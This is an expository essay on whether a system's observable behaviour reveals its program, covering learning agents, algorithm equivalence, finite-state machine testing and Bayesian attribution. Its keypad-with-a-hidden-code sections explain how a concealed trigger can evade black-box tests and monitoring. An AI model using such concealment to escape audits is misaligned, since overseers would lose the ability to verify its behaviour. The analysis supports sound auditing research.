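# Whether an AI system's behaviour reveals which algorithm it runs

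## Program, knowledge, chance and behaviour

An AI system is a computer program together with the information it has stored. Auditors, regulators and other outsiders usually see only what the system does, such as the answers it gives or the moves it plays. Whether such behaviour reveals the underlying program is an old question in several fields. Computer scientists encountered it when they tried to define an algorithm, and psychologists encountered it because they cannot directly observe the method a person uses to think. Behaviour narrows down the possible programs, but seldom to just one. How far it narrows them depends on what else the observer knows and on what counts as the same program.

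Suppose two delivery vans, one red and one blue, carry identical copies of a route-planning program. Two roads lead to the depot. The program stores an estimate of how long each road takes, starting at 25 minutes for both. It picks the road with the lower estimate, or picks at random if they are equal. After each trip, it replaces the estimate for the road it used with the average of the old estimate and the new time. On Monday, both vans randomly pick the north road. The red van is delayed by an accident and takes 35 minutes, so its estimate for that road rises to 30. The blue van leaves later, when the road is clear, and takes 15 minutes, so its estimate falls to 20. On Tuesday, both vans get the same instruction, but the red van goes south and the blue van goes north. If the roads stay as they are, the vans will keep taking different routes indefinitely.

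The vans run the same program, but a fleet manager who has only the list of roads taken might well conclude that they run two different ones. Explaining why that conclusion is wrong requires a few definitions.

The *program* is the set of instructions a system executes, as distinct from the data it stores. *Knowledge* is everything the system has stored that affects its next action. In this broad sense, the vans' knowledge is just two numbers, but in other systems it can include facts, memories or the conversation so far. *Experience* is the sequence of inputs and results from which the system acquired its knowledge. Random choices in software usually come from a *random seed*, a starting number from which the program generates all of them, so the same seed gives the same choices. *Behaviour* is what an outside observer could record the system doing. The route planner is a *hard-coded system*,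 meaning that people wrote its instructions and those instructions stay fixed while it runs, even though its stored data, and therefore its routes, change.

One step of any such system fits in a line:

(y, K′) = P(K, x, r)

Here P is the program, K its current knowledge, x the input and r a random draw. Each step produces an output y and updates the knowledge to K′, which the next step uses. The output at any later step therefore depends on the program, its initial knowledge, and every input and draw up to that point. On Tuesday the vans differed only in K, since they had the same P and x and there was no tie for a draw to settle. If Monday's draws had come out differently, the vans would have gone different ways before either had learned anything.

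The change from K to K′ also complicates testing, since a trial trip alters the estimates it was meant to test. Yampolskiy (2024), in *On monitorability of AI*, says that an observer must stop a system from learning to assess its state. That is true of the vans, but it matters less where an operator can reset the system to a saved state after each test.

### Why a record of behaviour does not fix the program

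The argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. What a system does at a given moment depends on its program, its knowledge, the input and a random draw.
2. Someone who monitors its behaviour sees the outputs and perhaps the inputs, but not the program, the knowledge or the draws.
3. Different combinations of program, knowledge and draws can produce the same outputs from the same inputs.
4. So the record of behaviour does not, by itself, fix the program.

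Premise 1 only restates the model. Premise 2 describes an arrangement between the observer and the owner of the system, which the owner could change by handing over logs or code. The argument depends mostly on premise 3, which can be shown to hold in general. A programmer can rewrite any program that starts from stored knowledge as a longer program with that knowledge included in its instructions as starting values. The new system has different instructions and an empty store, but no input will distinguish it from the original. The reverse is also possible, because an interpreter, the kind of program that runs code written in a language such as Python, treats another program's instructions as data and carries them out. A programmer can therefore move material between program and knowledge without changing the system's visible behaviour.

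Behaviour can still rule programs out. If the blue van had gone straight back to the north road after an hour-long jam there, it could not have been running the planner described above. Where random draws play a larger part, a surprising output makes a program less likely without excluding it. The conclusion also applies only to behaviour by itself. An observer who already knows that only two programs are in question, or who can set the system's knowledge before the test, may be able to tell the programs apart quite easily.

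The fleet manager's mistake about the red and blue vans is a *false difference*, which is inferring two programs from two behaviours when one program produced both. The opposite mistake, a *false match*, is inferring one program from one behaviour when different programs produced it. Suppose a green van's program has a single instruction, to take the north road, and its record is the same as the blue van's all week. A manager who concluded that the two vans share a planner would be wrong.

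Fuller records help prevent a false difference. A manager who had seen the trip times of 35 and 15 minutes could have explained the difference. Such records help much less with a false match, because the blue and green vans would look alike in any record of an ordinary week. A new circumstance, such as an hour-long jam, would separate them. The jam would push the blue van's estimate well above 25 minutes and send it south the next day, while the green van would drive into the same jam every morning. Nobody can stage every circumstance, so vans that have behaved alike so far could still behave differently later.

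### What counts as the same algorithm

A sceptic could fairly object to the trick with the typed-in knowledge, because copying a number from the store into the code changes the program but hardly changes the *algorithm*, the step-by-step method that a program carries out and that several programs can share. Whether two systems run the same algorithm therefore depends on what "the same" means. It could mean that they compute the same function, giving the same output for every input; that they use the same method to do so; or that they execute identical code. For neural networks, it could also mean that they have the same *weights*, the numbers set during training that determine what the network computes.

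Insertion sort and mergesort return the same output for every list of numbers, so they cannot be told apart from inputs and outputs alone, however many are recorded. Their methods are very different. Insertion sort takes the items one at a time and moves each left into its place among those already sorted. Mergesort splits the list into single items and then merges neighbouring pieces, always taking the smaller of the two front items. Given 5, 2, 4, 1, both return 1, 2, 4, 5, but insertion sort makes six comparisons and mergesort makes five. For 1,000 different numbers in reverse order, insertion sort makes 499,500 comparisons and mergesort makes fewer than 10,000.

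The psychologist Michael Dawson, in LibreTexts' *Algorithms from Artifacts*, notes that descriptions of sorting methods fill hundreds of pages, and that in principle infinitely many algorithms can produce any given mapping from inputs to outputs. He also describes how an observer can use timing and errors as evidence. If a sealed calculator takes steadily longer over 9 × 1, 9 × 2, 9 × 3 and so on, it may be multiplying by repeated addition. People who forget to carry when they do sums in their heads are probably working column by column. Timing and errors are both part of behaviour, so a monitor that measures timing has more evidence than one that only reads a transcript. This evidence is only suggestive, because a programmer could slow mergesort down with idle loops until its timings looked like those of insertion sort.

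The most extreme example of two methods producing the same behaviour comes from philosophy. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block imagined programmers who list every conversation that people could type in an hour and in which one side's remarks make sense throughout. The list is finite because people can type only finitely many strings of letters in an hour. When a questioner types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. After the questioner's next sentence, the machine does the same with all three sentences so far and prints the fourth. In another version, the programmers store a tree with one reply to each possible remark and a new branch for everything the questioner might say next. If they chose the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give, the machine would chat like her, but Block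 concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster".

Nobody could build this machine, because it would have to store too many conversations. An hour of conversation at 60 words a minute is 3,600 words, and with a vocabulary of 10,000 the number of possible sequences is a 1 followed by 14,400 zeros. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but the sensible ones would still be too many to store. Block's argument requires only that the machine be possible in principle, and the machine fits the four-part model very clearly: the program is a short search routine, the knowledge is the whole list plus the conversation so far, the input is the latest remark, and the draw picks among the conversations that fit. Block answers the objection that such a machine would lack information about current events by saying that the programmers could update it periodically. An update would change the knowledge but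 not the program.

Block wanted to show that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, but philosophers have disputed that conclusion. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not the nature of its processes. Whichever view of intelligence is right, a lookup table and a person could still leave the same one-hour transcript. Block's second example does not require an impossible amount of storage. Jones, who need not be any good at chess, plays two grandmasters at once, with black against one and white against the other, and relays each one's moves to the other. Anyone who watched only one board would credit Jones with a method for playing chess that he does not have.

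David Marr, who studied vision, proposed three levels of analysis that distinguish these cases. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes the levels and applies them to neural networks. The computational level concerns what the system computes and why that is the right thing to compute. The algorithmic level concerns how the system represents its inputs and outputs and the steps it takes to get from one to the other. The implementation level concerns the physical machinery. Insertion sort and mergesort are the same at the computational level but differ at the algorithmic level, while mergesort on a phone and mergesort on a server differ only in implementation. A record of inputs and outputs alone provides evidence about the computational level but leaves the other two mostly undetermined.

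The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn thought that a computer model of human thinking should do more than give the same answers as people, which makes it only "weakly equivalent" to them. In *Computation and Cognition*, Pylyshyn (1984) asked for strong equivalence, which requires the model to pass through each of the thinker's representational states, with no further representational states hidden inside a step. What counts as a single step depends on the operations built into the underlying machine, which Pylyshyn called its functional architecture. For example, some machines have a built-in operation that fetches an item by its name in one step. Alan Turing's original machine, which stores symbols in a row on a tape, has no such operation, so a method that relies on it cannot run there directly.

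Pylyshyn's lecture notes, *What is Cognitive Science?* (1998), show how an observer might sort the evidence. They list questions about a desk calculator that call for different kinds of answer. Faint printing calls for an electrical or mechanical explanation. The algorithm explains why logarithms of large numbers take longer than logarithms of small ones, while sums take the same time at any size. If the calculator gives the logarithm of 1 especially fast, someone may have stored the answer in advance, as in Block's machine.

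Strong equivalence is a demanding standard, and evidence can refute it more easily than confirm it. Researchers can ask people to think aloud, film their hands, track their eyes or time their responses, and any sign of an intermediate state shows that what looked like one step was really several. The absence of such signs shows very little. Pylyshyn concedes that his tests can reveal the need for a finer analysis but can never show that the analysis is fine enough. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* goes further and concludes that researchers must study the procedures of human thought together with the brain processes that carry them out. By that standard, an observer outside a system would need access to its internal processes.

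The logician Richard Shore asked for a precise rule for when two programs express the same algorithm. *When are two algorithms the same?* (Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich, 2008) argues that no such rule exists, even if it could use details that can't be observed from outside. For example, one version of Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers repeatedly divides and keeps the remainder, while another repeatedly subtracts the smaller number from the larger. For 48 and 18, the dividing version produces the remainders 12, 6 and 0 and returns 6. The subtracting version produces 30, 12, 6 and 6 before it returns 6. People usually give the dividing version under Euclid's name, although Euclid wrote something closer to the subtracting one. On a primitive machine that writes numbers as rows of strokes, the natural way to divide is to subtract repeatedly, so the two versions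 become the same program.

Whether two programs count as the same algorithm can also depend on the purpose of the comparison. Suppose a program has to compute g(x) and feed the result into f. It can store the whole of g(x), which is quick but takes space, or recompute each character of g(x) whenever f needs one, which saves space but takes longer. These are different algorithms to a programmer short of memory, but the choice may be an implementation detail to someone with plenty of memory and time.

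The strongest objection to Shore's hope comes from the way Blass sorts exam papers. He deals them into small stacks, sorts each stack by insertion and then merges the stacks. This is mergesort if each stack holds one paper, and insertion sort if a single stack holds them all. Changing the stack size a little at a time therefore leads from mergesort to insertion sort by steps that need not seem like changes of algorithm. But a rule of the kind Shore wanted has to be transitive, so that if A is the same as B and B is the same as C, then A is the same as C. If no small step changes the algorithm, such a rule would make mergesort and insertion sort the same algorithm, which hardly anyone would accept.

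(Blass and colleagues also use the phrase "behavioral equivalence", and it is easy to misread. They mean that two programs have the same states, the same starting states and the same transitions between states, a much stricter condition than giving the same outputs. Renaming a variable is enough to break it.)

Others have kept trying to define when two programs run the same algorithm. *Execution traces and reduction sequences* (2023) defines an algorithm as a set of execution traces, so that two differently written programs which return a true-or-false value unchanged count as one algorithm. Doubrovinski (2025), in *A metric on programs computing the same function*, replaces the yes-or-no question with a distance. It is based on chains of rewriting rules that turn one program into another, where no rule ever changes what any program computes. Each chain's score is the length of the shortest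 description of its most complicated rule, and the distance between two programs is the lowest score of any chain connecting them.

Doubrovinski proves that every computable function can be computed by programs that are arbitrarily far apart. So even a guarantee that two systems give the same output for every input, which is more than any test provides, would not limit how different their programs could be. The preprint also proves that, for functions defined on infinitely many inputs, no procedure can estimate the distance even to within a constant factor. Although the mathematics is elegant, the measure is of no use for auditing.

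If Blass and colleagues are right, it is sensible to say which kind of sameness matters and why. An auditor who suspects that a company replaced its system needs to compare code and weights. Someone worried about how a system will act in an unfamiliar case needs to know its method. Output records alone can't settle either question, since even adding a comment changes the code without changing any output. But if neither program makes random choices or carries anything over from earlier inputs, different outputs for the same input show that the programs compute different functions.

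### The line between program and knowledge in a language model

A language model is a neural network that continues a text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. For every token, the code that runs the model turns the text so far into numbers, passes them through a fixed series of multiplications by the weights, computes a probability for each possible next token, draws one at random using these probabilities, and adds it to the text. This code is short and generic, and it can run a different model by loading another set of weights with the same layout.

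In the formula, P is that code. K holds the weights, the conversation so far and any other stored information, such as standing instructions from the operator that the user never sees. The user's latest message is x, and r is the series of random draws that picks the tokens of the reply, y. After the reply, K′ contains the longer conversation and usually the same weights. Two people who ask one model the same question at the end of different conversations can therefore get different answers, just as the red and blue vans took different roads. Yampolskiy's worry about systems that learn while someone watches them is less serious here, because starting a new conversation clears most of what the last one added.

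By the definitions above, the weights count as knowledge. Two rival chatbots may therefore run nearly identical code yet answer very differently, which makes it much less interesting to ask whether they run "the same program". Like Block's machine, each chatbot has a short routine that works on an enormous store. But Block's machine stores finished replies, whereas weights are numbers used to compute each reply, including replies to questions that nobody anticipated. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that networks memorise some answers and handle others with unreliable rules of thumb, but they point to cases in which researchers have found genuine algorithms in networks.

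Engineers write only the short, generic code that trains and runs a language model. The model's algorithms form in its weights during training. Networks can learn to add two numbers in different ways, and people who ask which algorithm a model uses are asking about its weights. Pylyshyn would say that when a machine can run an algorithm only by emulating each step with combinations of other operations, the emulated machine runs the algorithm directly and the underlying machine does not. On this view, the generic code carries out multiplications, and a learned method of addition runs at a level above it.

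Ayonrinde and Jaburi stress that researchers can know every weight in a network exactly and compute its output for any input without understanding how the network produces it. They call a proposed explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's own, layer by layer. Explanatory faithfulness is the stricter test, close to Pylyshyn's strong equivalence, and checking it requires access to the network's internals.

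There is also a case for counting the weights as part of the program. They stay fixed from one conversation to the next, and they determine most of what written instructions determine in older software. An auditor checking whether a company still serves the model it declared will want the weights to match. The danger is changing the definition partway through an argument. Two chatbots with the same code and different weights run the same program if "program" means only the code, but different programs if it includes the weights. An observer who reports "different programs" could therefore be right or wrong depending only on the definition. It is safer to use "program" for the code alone and to say "the same weights" when the weights have to match.

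## What tests of inputs and outputs can establish in principle

In his 1956 paper *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines*, the mathematician Edward Moore asked what an experimenter could learn about a sealed machine by pressing its buttons and reading its display. The experimenter may press the buttons in any order, for as long as they like. Someone with *black-box access* to an AI system, who can only send inputs and read outputs, is in much the same position.

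Moore's machines are a simple case of the formula (y, K′) = P(K, x, r). They make no random draws, so r drops out, and K can take only finitely many values, which are the machine's *states*. The program P is then just a table that gives the output and the next state for every combination of state and input. (In Moore's own version the output depends on the state alone. The variant here, in which it also depends on the input, is named after George Mealy.)

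Two machines are *equivalent* if, from their starting states, they give the same outputs for every sequence of inputs. *Componentwise Automata Learning for System Integration (Extended Version)* (2025) uses this definition, as do many other works.

Moore proved that no finite experiment can identify a sealed machine, even up to equivalence, because some other machine would give the same answers during the experiment and behave differently later. Vaandrager and Melse (2024), in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*, give a short version of the argument. If the longest test has N inputs, another machine could use a counter to copy the first one for N inputs and then do something else. If the experimenter raises N, a machine with a longer counter would still pass.

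### A keypad with a hidden code

A machine that counts to a million before it misbehaves needs at least a million states. Moore also described machines that work like combination locks, which can hide a fault with far fewer states.

Suppose an ordinary keypad shows each digit as someone presses it. It needs only one state, because what it shows never depends on earlier digits. A second keypad does the same, except that it shows an E in place of the final 2 when someone enters 7392. This keypad has four states, one for each number of correct digits received so far, from zero to three. A wrong digit sets the count back to zero.

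A tester who restarts the keypad before each attempt may have to try all 10,000 four-digit sequences, because any sequence left out could be the code. Each further digit in the code adds one state to the machine and multiplies the number of sequences by ten. At one attempt per second, trying every sequence takes less than three hours for four digits, more than three years for eight and over 30,000 years for twelve. A code of four words from a vocabulary of 10,000 would have 10,000 trillion possibilities.

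In a digital lock that MIT OpenCourseWare uses as a teaching example, a wrong entry doesn't necessarily send the machine back to the start, because the last few inputs may already be the beginning of a correct sequence. A tester can search such a lock faster by overlapping the attempts. A single stream of 10,003 digits can contain every four-digit sequence, whereas separate attempts take 40,000 presses. But the number of presses still grows about tenfold with each digit added to the code.

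### What a limit on the number of states restores

If the tester already knows that the keypad has at most four states, finding no fault in any of the 10,000 sequences proves that it is equivalent to the ordinary keypad. The keypad can reach each of its reachable states within three presses, so any fault must show up by the fourth.

M. P. Vasilevskii in 1973 and Tsun Chow in 1978 independently turned this idea into a general method. The method determines whether an unknown machine with at most m states is equivalent to a machine with a known table, usually the specification. Chow proves in *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines* that a finite set of tests is always enough to decide this. Each test brings the machine to a state, gives it one input, and then checks which state it has moved to by giving further inputs that produce different outputs from different states.

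A turnstile, which Vaandrager and Melse also use as an example, shows why the last step is necessary. The plan has two states, locked and unlocked. A coin unlocks the turnstile without any visible response. Pushing the bar does nothing while the turnstile is locked, but while it is unlocked, a push lets the person through and locks it again. A tester might try each combination of state and input once: push, coin, coin, push. A faulty turnstile that stays unlocked after the first person goes through would pass this test, because the test ends before anyone pushes the bar again.

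Chow's method needs three tests, each on a freshly started turnstile: push, push; coin, coin, push; and coin, push, push. The last test catches the fault. Any machine with at most two states that passes all three must be equivalent to the plan, because the results determine every entry in its table.

If the turnstile may have one more state than the plan, the tester has to add an input before the final push of each test. That input can be a coin or a push, so the number of tests doubles to six. Each further state doubles it again, so ten extra states require 3,072 tests and thirty require more than 3 billion. The keypad has ten possible inputs, so each extra state multiplies the number of tests by ten, as each extra digit in the code did.

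A low limit on extra states is hard to justify for a sealed system. Vaandrager and Melse point out that each additional yes-or-no variable in a program can double the number of states. Five such variables could give the turnstile 64 states, 62 more than the plan has, and the method would then need about 14 billion billion tests. Peleska (2008) notes that real hardware always has a finite number of states, but too many to make testing for equivalence practical. A thousand bytes of memory can hold more than 10^2,400 different patterns. A chatbot with fixed weights, a vocabulary of 10,000 words and conversations of up to 1,000 words could have about 10^4,000 states, since each possible conversation might lead to different behaviour. Rice's theorem implies that no general procedure could decide equivalence for programs with no limit on memory, even from the source code.

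Chow applied the method by hand to three designs, comparing each design's responses with what its specification required:

| System | Size of the part tested | Test sequences | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphics command language | 7 states, 18 inputs | about 400 | 8 errors |
| Process control | 5 states, 4 inputs | 48 | 1 subtle error |
| Telephone switching | 11 states, 5 inputs | 135 | no errors in the few sequences checked |

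The process-control error best shows the method's value, because common ways of choosing tests, such as exercising every branch of the program once, could have missed it. But the systems were small, and Chow had already simplified the telephone design, which originally had 23 states. In all three cases, Chow assumed that the correct version had no more states than the design. Chow admits that people have to estimate the limit on states, so the proof of equivalence is only as reliable as their estimate.

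Vaandrager and Melse replace the limit on states with the assumption that every state of the real machine lies within a few inputs of states that the tester reaches in ordinary use. They prove that several existing methods, including Chow's, already cover all such machines. For the turnstile, the 3,072 tests that cover every machine with up to twelve states also cover machines with as many as 3,071 states, provided that each state is at most ten inputs away from the freshly started turnstile or from the one that has just taken a coin. The assumption is reasonable for accidental bugs, which often lie close to ordinary use, but it offers little protection against someone who hides a code on purpose, because they can make the code longer.

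All these methods require each test to begin from the same state, and Moore showed why this matters. Suppose a machine has three states and two buttons. Button A shows "yes" in state 3 and "no" in the others. Button B shows "yes" in state 2 and "no" in the others. Pressing either button sends the machine to state 1. If the machine begins in state 1, no sequence of presses can reveal that, even to someone who has the complete table. Pressing A first rules out only state 3, and further presses can't distinguish states 1 and 2 because the machine is now in state 1 whichever it began in. Pressing B first leaves states 1 and 3 indistinguishable for the same reason. The experimenter needs a second copy in the same starting state, or a way to restore the first machine to that state.

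Restoring a system to its initial state can take a lot of work, particularly if it has learned from earlier tests. *Using a Minimal Number of Resets when Testing from a Finite State Machine* notes that each reset may require a person to intervene. Resets also split testing into shorter sequences, which the paper notes may reduce the chance of finding a fault that involves extra states. For example, if the keypad were reset after every ten digits, no number of tests would find a twelve-digit code.

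### Learning an unknown machine

Chow's method compares a machine with a specification, but an observer may have no specification and want to work out the machine's table from scratch. Angluin (1987), in *Learning Regular Sets from Queries and Counterexamples*, gave a procedure for doing this with two kinds of question. In a *membership query*, the observer asks how the machine responds to a particular input sequence, which anyone with black-box access can find out by trying it. In an *equivalence query*, the observer proposes a complete machine and asks whether it behaves the same as the real one. If it doesn't, the "teacher" who answers the questions supplies a counterexample, an input sequence on which the two differ.

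Suppose a box has one button and a lamp, which is lit at the start and after every third press. The learner sees that the lamp is lit at first, goes out after one press and is still out after two. The simplest machine that fits has two states, lit and dark, and stays dark after the first press. The learner proposes this machine, and the teacher replies that the lamp is lit after three presses. The learner can now infer that the box was in different states after one press and after two, although the lamp was dark both times, because one more press lights the lamp only in the second case. After a few more membership queries, the learner proposes a cycle of three states, which is correct.

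Angluin proved that this procedure always finds an equivalent machine, and that the number of queries grows only as a fixed power of the number of states and the length of the counterexamples. This result depends on the teacher. According to lecture notes from the University of Warsaw, membership queries alone can never be enough, because infinitely many machines fit any finite set of answers. Equivalence queries alone would eventually be enough, since the learner could propose every possible machine in turn, but *Learning Regular Languages from Counterexamples* reports that no learner using only equivalence queries can be efficient for all finite machines.

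A teacher's counterexample can save the learner many tests. If the learner proposes that the keypad is an ordinary one, the teacher replies with the hidden code, 7392, which could otherwise take up to 10,000 attempts to find. An outsider testing a sealed system has no such teacher. They could use Chow's tests instead, but these again require a limit on the number of states. They could also draw inputs at random and accept a proposed machine if its outputs match the system's for all of them. Angluin (1988) compares this approach with equivalence queries in *Queries and Concept Learning*.

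Random testing gives a weaker guarantee, but often a useful one. If a proposed machine is wrong on 1% of the inputs the tester draws from, 300 random inputs will expose the mistake about 95% of the time. For the keypad, where the proposed machine is wrong on only one sequence in 10,000, 300 random attempts will find the code about 3% of the time. The guarantee also depends on later users choosing their inputs in the same way as the tester, and someone who knows the code will not choose at random.

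Even a perfect teacher would not reveal which table is actually inside the box. For any behaviour that a finite machine can produce, exactly one smallest machine produces it, apart from the names of the states. Merging states that behave alike turns every other machine with the same behaviour into this one (slides by Maler and Mens). Angluin's procedure finds the smallest machine, so the learner would propose the same three-state cycle whether the lamp box ran through six states or kept a running total of presses and divided it by three.

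In *Language Identification in the Limit* (1967), E. Mark Gold asked whether a learner who has no teacher and only observes, revising a guess as observations arrive, will eventually settle on a correct one. For many classes of programs, a simple method achieves this. The learner lists all the candidates and always guesses the first one that fits every observation so far. If a correct program is on the list, the observations will eventually rule out every incorrect program above it, after which the guess never changes. The method requires every program on the list to finish its calculation for every input, and Gold showed that no learner can succeed for all computable functions.

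The learner doesn't know when the guess has become correct. Suppose the first program on a list sends a van north every day, and the others send it north for one day, two days, three days and so on, and south after that. A learner who has watched a van go north for 30 days guesses the first program. That guess may be right, or the van may turn south tomorrow, and the record so far is the same in both cases. *Hypercomputation* (2012) describes the same difficulty with trial-and-error procedures, which logicians had studied since 1965. Such a procedure may change its answer any finite number of times, and nobody has a general way to tell whether the latest answer is final.

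Gold's learner, like Angluin's, finds a program with the right behaviour, and the order of the list determines which one. If two programs on the list behave identically, the learner will never choose the later one, even if that is the one running.

### Attributing an output to one algorithm

Yampolskiy (2016), in *On the Origin of Samples*, argues for a more general limit. In his main example, scientists must sort 50 naturally evolved organisms and 50 engineered ones by origin. Because the numbers are equal, neither origin is more likely beforehand. The scientists see only the organisms, which Yampolskiy treats as the outputs of two kinds of algorithm, evolution and engineering.

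Much of the evidence people would use to tell whether something evolved or was designed fits both origins. Similar DNA suggests that one species evolved from another, but successive versions of Windows also share code because programmers reuse it. Flightless birds have wings left over from their ancestors, but designed objects can have leftover features too, such as the ashtrays in aeroplanes from when passengers smoked.

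Yampolskiy argues that once someone has captured the statistical properties of an algorithm's outputs, they can write another algorithm that imitates them. An engineered algorithm can produce any pattern that a computer can produce, and so can an evolutionary algorithm with unlimited time. He concludes that an observer can never attribute a sample to either kind of algorithm with certainty and can only estimate probabilities. However, an observer who can watch and analyse the generator at work can be certain which process it uses. For a computer program, this has to mean examining the steps that produce the output, because watching answers appear on a screen only provides more samples.

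The paper claims in its abstract that the problem is unsolvable in the general case if resources are unlimited and the candidates are equally likely beforehand, but in its conclusion it claims only that attribution is impossible for some samples. The weaker claim is easier to defend, because two algorithms may both be able to produce a sample without being equally likely to produce it. For example, a fair coin and a coin with two heads can both land heads ten times in a row, but the fair coin has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of doing so. Someone who picked one of the two coins at random and saw ten heads would have very good reason to think it was the one with two heads, even though both were equally likely to be picked. Attribution becomes impossible only when both algorithms produce every possible sample with the same probability.

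Real programs also have limited resources, which rules out many imitations. If a system promptly gives the correct product of any two 100-digit numbers, it can't be looking up answers in a complete table, because the table would need about 10^200 entries. Block's conversation machine is ruled out as a realistic candidate for the same reason. Yampolskiy argues similarly that, because evolution is slow, a complex organism that formed in a short time could not have evolved naturally, and that a long readable message in an organism's DNA would show that someone had engineered it. Resource limits don't exclude every alternative, though, since insertion sort and mergesort both run easily on an ordinary computer.

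Candidates are rarely equally likely before testing. Yampolskiy describes attribution as part of a larger problem known as *Solomonoff induction*, a mathematical ideal for choosing among all the programs that could have produced some data. It favours shorter programs, roughly halving the starting probability for each additional bit of length. In practice, an auditor has more ordinary reasons for favouring one candidate, such as a contract, a purchase record or knowledge of what a company can afford to run. Yampolskiy's laboratory experiment removes such information by using equal numbers for each candidate, but an auditor has no reason to ignore it.

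### Candidate programs and Bayes' rule

*Bayes' rule* shows how to combine these starting probabilities with a record of behaviour:

P(program | record) = P(record | program) × P(program) / P(record)

Here P(program) is the program's probability before the test, and P(record | program) is the chance that the program would produce this record. The rule divides their product by P(record), the sum of these products over all the candidate programs, so that the programs' probabilities after the test add up to 1.

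Suppose a fleet manager receives ten new vans, all with the same route planner, and knows that the planner came from either supplier A or supplier B. In a new van, both planners choose between two roads at random. A's planner chooses each road half the time, while B's chooses the north road four times in five. On the first morning, eight of the ten vans go north. The probability of this exact set of choices is 0.5^10, or about 0.00098, with A's planner, and 0.8^8 × 0.2^2, or about 0.0067, with B's. If A and B were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the planner came from B is now 87%. If the manager had good reason to think that A supplies nine fleets in ten, it is only 43%. With twenty vans, sixteen of which went north, equal starting probabilities would have given about 98%.

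Suppose there is also a supplier C, whose planner is written differently from B's but also chooses north four times in five. If all three suppliers are equally likely at the start, the first ten vans leave B and C at about 47% each and A at 7%. More vans would push A towards zero, but B could never rise above 50%. When two programs give every possible record the same probability, no record can change how likely one is relative to the other. If a hundred suppliers sold planners that behaved like B's and all were equally likely at the start, none could ever get above 1%.

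The manager can therefore identify the program when only A and B are on the list, but once C is added, the same test can at best narrow it down to a pair. Fingerprinting methods, which use statistical patterns in outputs to pick out one known AI system from a list, depend on the list having no such duplicates.

Bayes' rule also shows how little a partial search for a hidden code achieves. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 1% chance that a keypad has a four-digit code, with all 10,000 codes equally likely. After 5,000 attempts without a fault, the probability is still about 0.5%. After 9,000 it is about 0.1%. If the code would have eight digits, 10,000 attempts leave the probability almost unchanged, so the tester's confidence in the keypad comes almost entirely from what they believed about the manufacturer before the test.

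The list of candidates also has to include the program that is actually running, because Bayes' rule divides the probability only among the programs on the list. If the ten vans had come from a supplier whose planner sends nine out of ten new vans north, a manager who considered only A and B would still have concluded that B was 87% likely.

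## How experience makes copies of one program behave differently

Applying Bayes' rule requires the probability that a program would produce a given record. If the program learns, that probability depends on what has happened to the system so far, which an outside observer may know little about. After different experiences, identical copies of even a very simple learning program can permanently behave in opposite ways.

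### Two trials that can settle everything

Suppose a program repeatedly chooses between two options, A and B, each of which either succeeds or fails. It tries A once and then B once. After that, it always takes the option with the higher success rate so far, or A if the rates are equal. A succeeds 60% of the time and B 50%, but the program does not contain these figures. The program makes no random choices, so the only source of randomness is whether each attempt succeeds.

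Many copies of this program run separately, each with its own results. The two trials can turn out in four ways:

| Trial of A | Trial of B | Share of copies | What the copy does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| succeeds | fails | 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% | takes A for good |
| fails | fails | 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% | takes A for good |
| fails | succeeds | 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% | takes B for good |
| succeeds | succeeds | 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% | unsettled |

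If A succeeded and B failed, the copy always chooses A from then on. However often A fails later, its first success keeps its average above zero, while B's average stays at zero because the copy never tries B again. If both failed, the copy chooses A while the tie lasts, and A's first success puts it ahead permanently. If A failed and B succeeded, B's average stays above zero and the copy never tries A again. So after two trials, 50% of copies will choose only A from then on, and 20% will choose only B.

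If both options succeeded, the copy chooses A until A fails. A's average is then below B's 100%, so the copy switches to B. If A fails straight away, its average is 50%, and the copy uses B until B's average has also fallen to 50%. It then returns to A, because it chooses A when the averages are tied.

For two copies chosen at random, the chance that the first has committed to A and the second to B is 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%, and the reverse is equally likely. So in one pair out of five, the two copies have settled permanently on opposite options after only two trials each.

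The final proportion is higher, because the unsettled copies eventually settle too. If a copy used both options forever, its average for B would approach 50% and its average for the other option would approach 60%, so it would stop taking B. With probability 1, then, every copy ends up using a single option. The share q that ends up with B is at least 20%, and would be 50% if all the unsettled copies settled on B. Two copies end up on opposite options with probability 2q(1 − q), which is between 32% and 50%.

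An observer who sees only the choices would find one copy taking A every day and another taking B every day, and would probably conclude, wrongly, that they run different programs. Watching for longer would make this mistake more likely, because each further day would seem to confirm it. The observer might even report a fault in the second copy, which succeeds 50% of the time when it could succeed 60%.

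An unsettled copy may use A for a week, B for a month and then A again while its instructions stay the same. Only four stored numbers change, the counts of trials and successes for each option. Someone who sees these switches might wrongly think that a programmer has rewritten the copy, or that it can't be hard-coded because its behaviour keeps changing.

### What an observer learns from seeing the results

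The strongest reply is that this program is hard to recognise only because the observer can't see the results. Anyone who sees every trial and its outcome can do the same calculations as the program and predict each choice. If A failed and B succeeded, a copy of this program must take B next, and a system that took A would be running a different program. The same rule can therefore explain why two copies with different results choose opposite options.

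This reply is correct. Hidden experience causes the false difference, not learning alone. But a false match is still possible, as it was with the blue and green vans. Suppose a second program also tries each option once, but then sticks with the better one forever, taking A if they tied. It makes the same choices as the first program in three of the four cases. The two differ only if both trials succeed, because the first program then leaves A after A's next failure and the second doesn't.

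An observer who watches a single copy therefore has a 70% chance of never being able to tell the two programs apart, even if they see every result and however long they watch. Watching more copies makes this less likely. With ten copies, the chance that none has two early successes is 0.7^10, or about 3%.

The record also has to go back to the beginning. An observer who arrives after the first two trials may see a copy choose B every time, although B fails half the time, and find nothing in the later trials that explains it. The copy chooses B because A failed once before the observer arrived. If the program also made random draws, even a complete record of results would give only the probability of each choice.

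### Resetting copies and giving them the same history

An observer who can't see a system's experience may be able to erase it. Resetting the A-or-B program means setting its four numbers to zero, after which every copy tries A and then B, whatever it was doing before.

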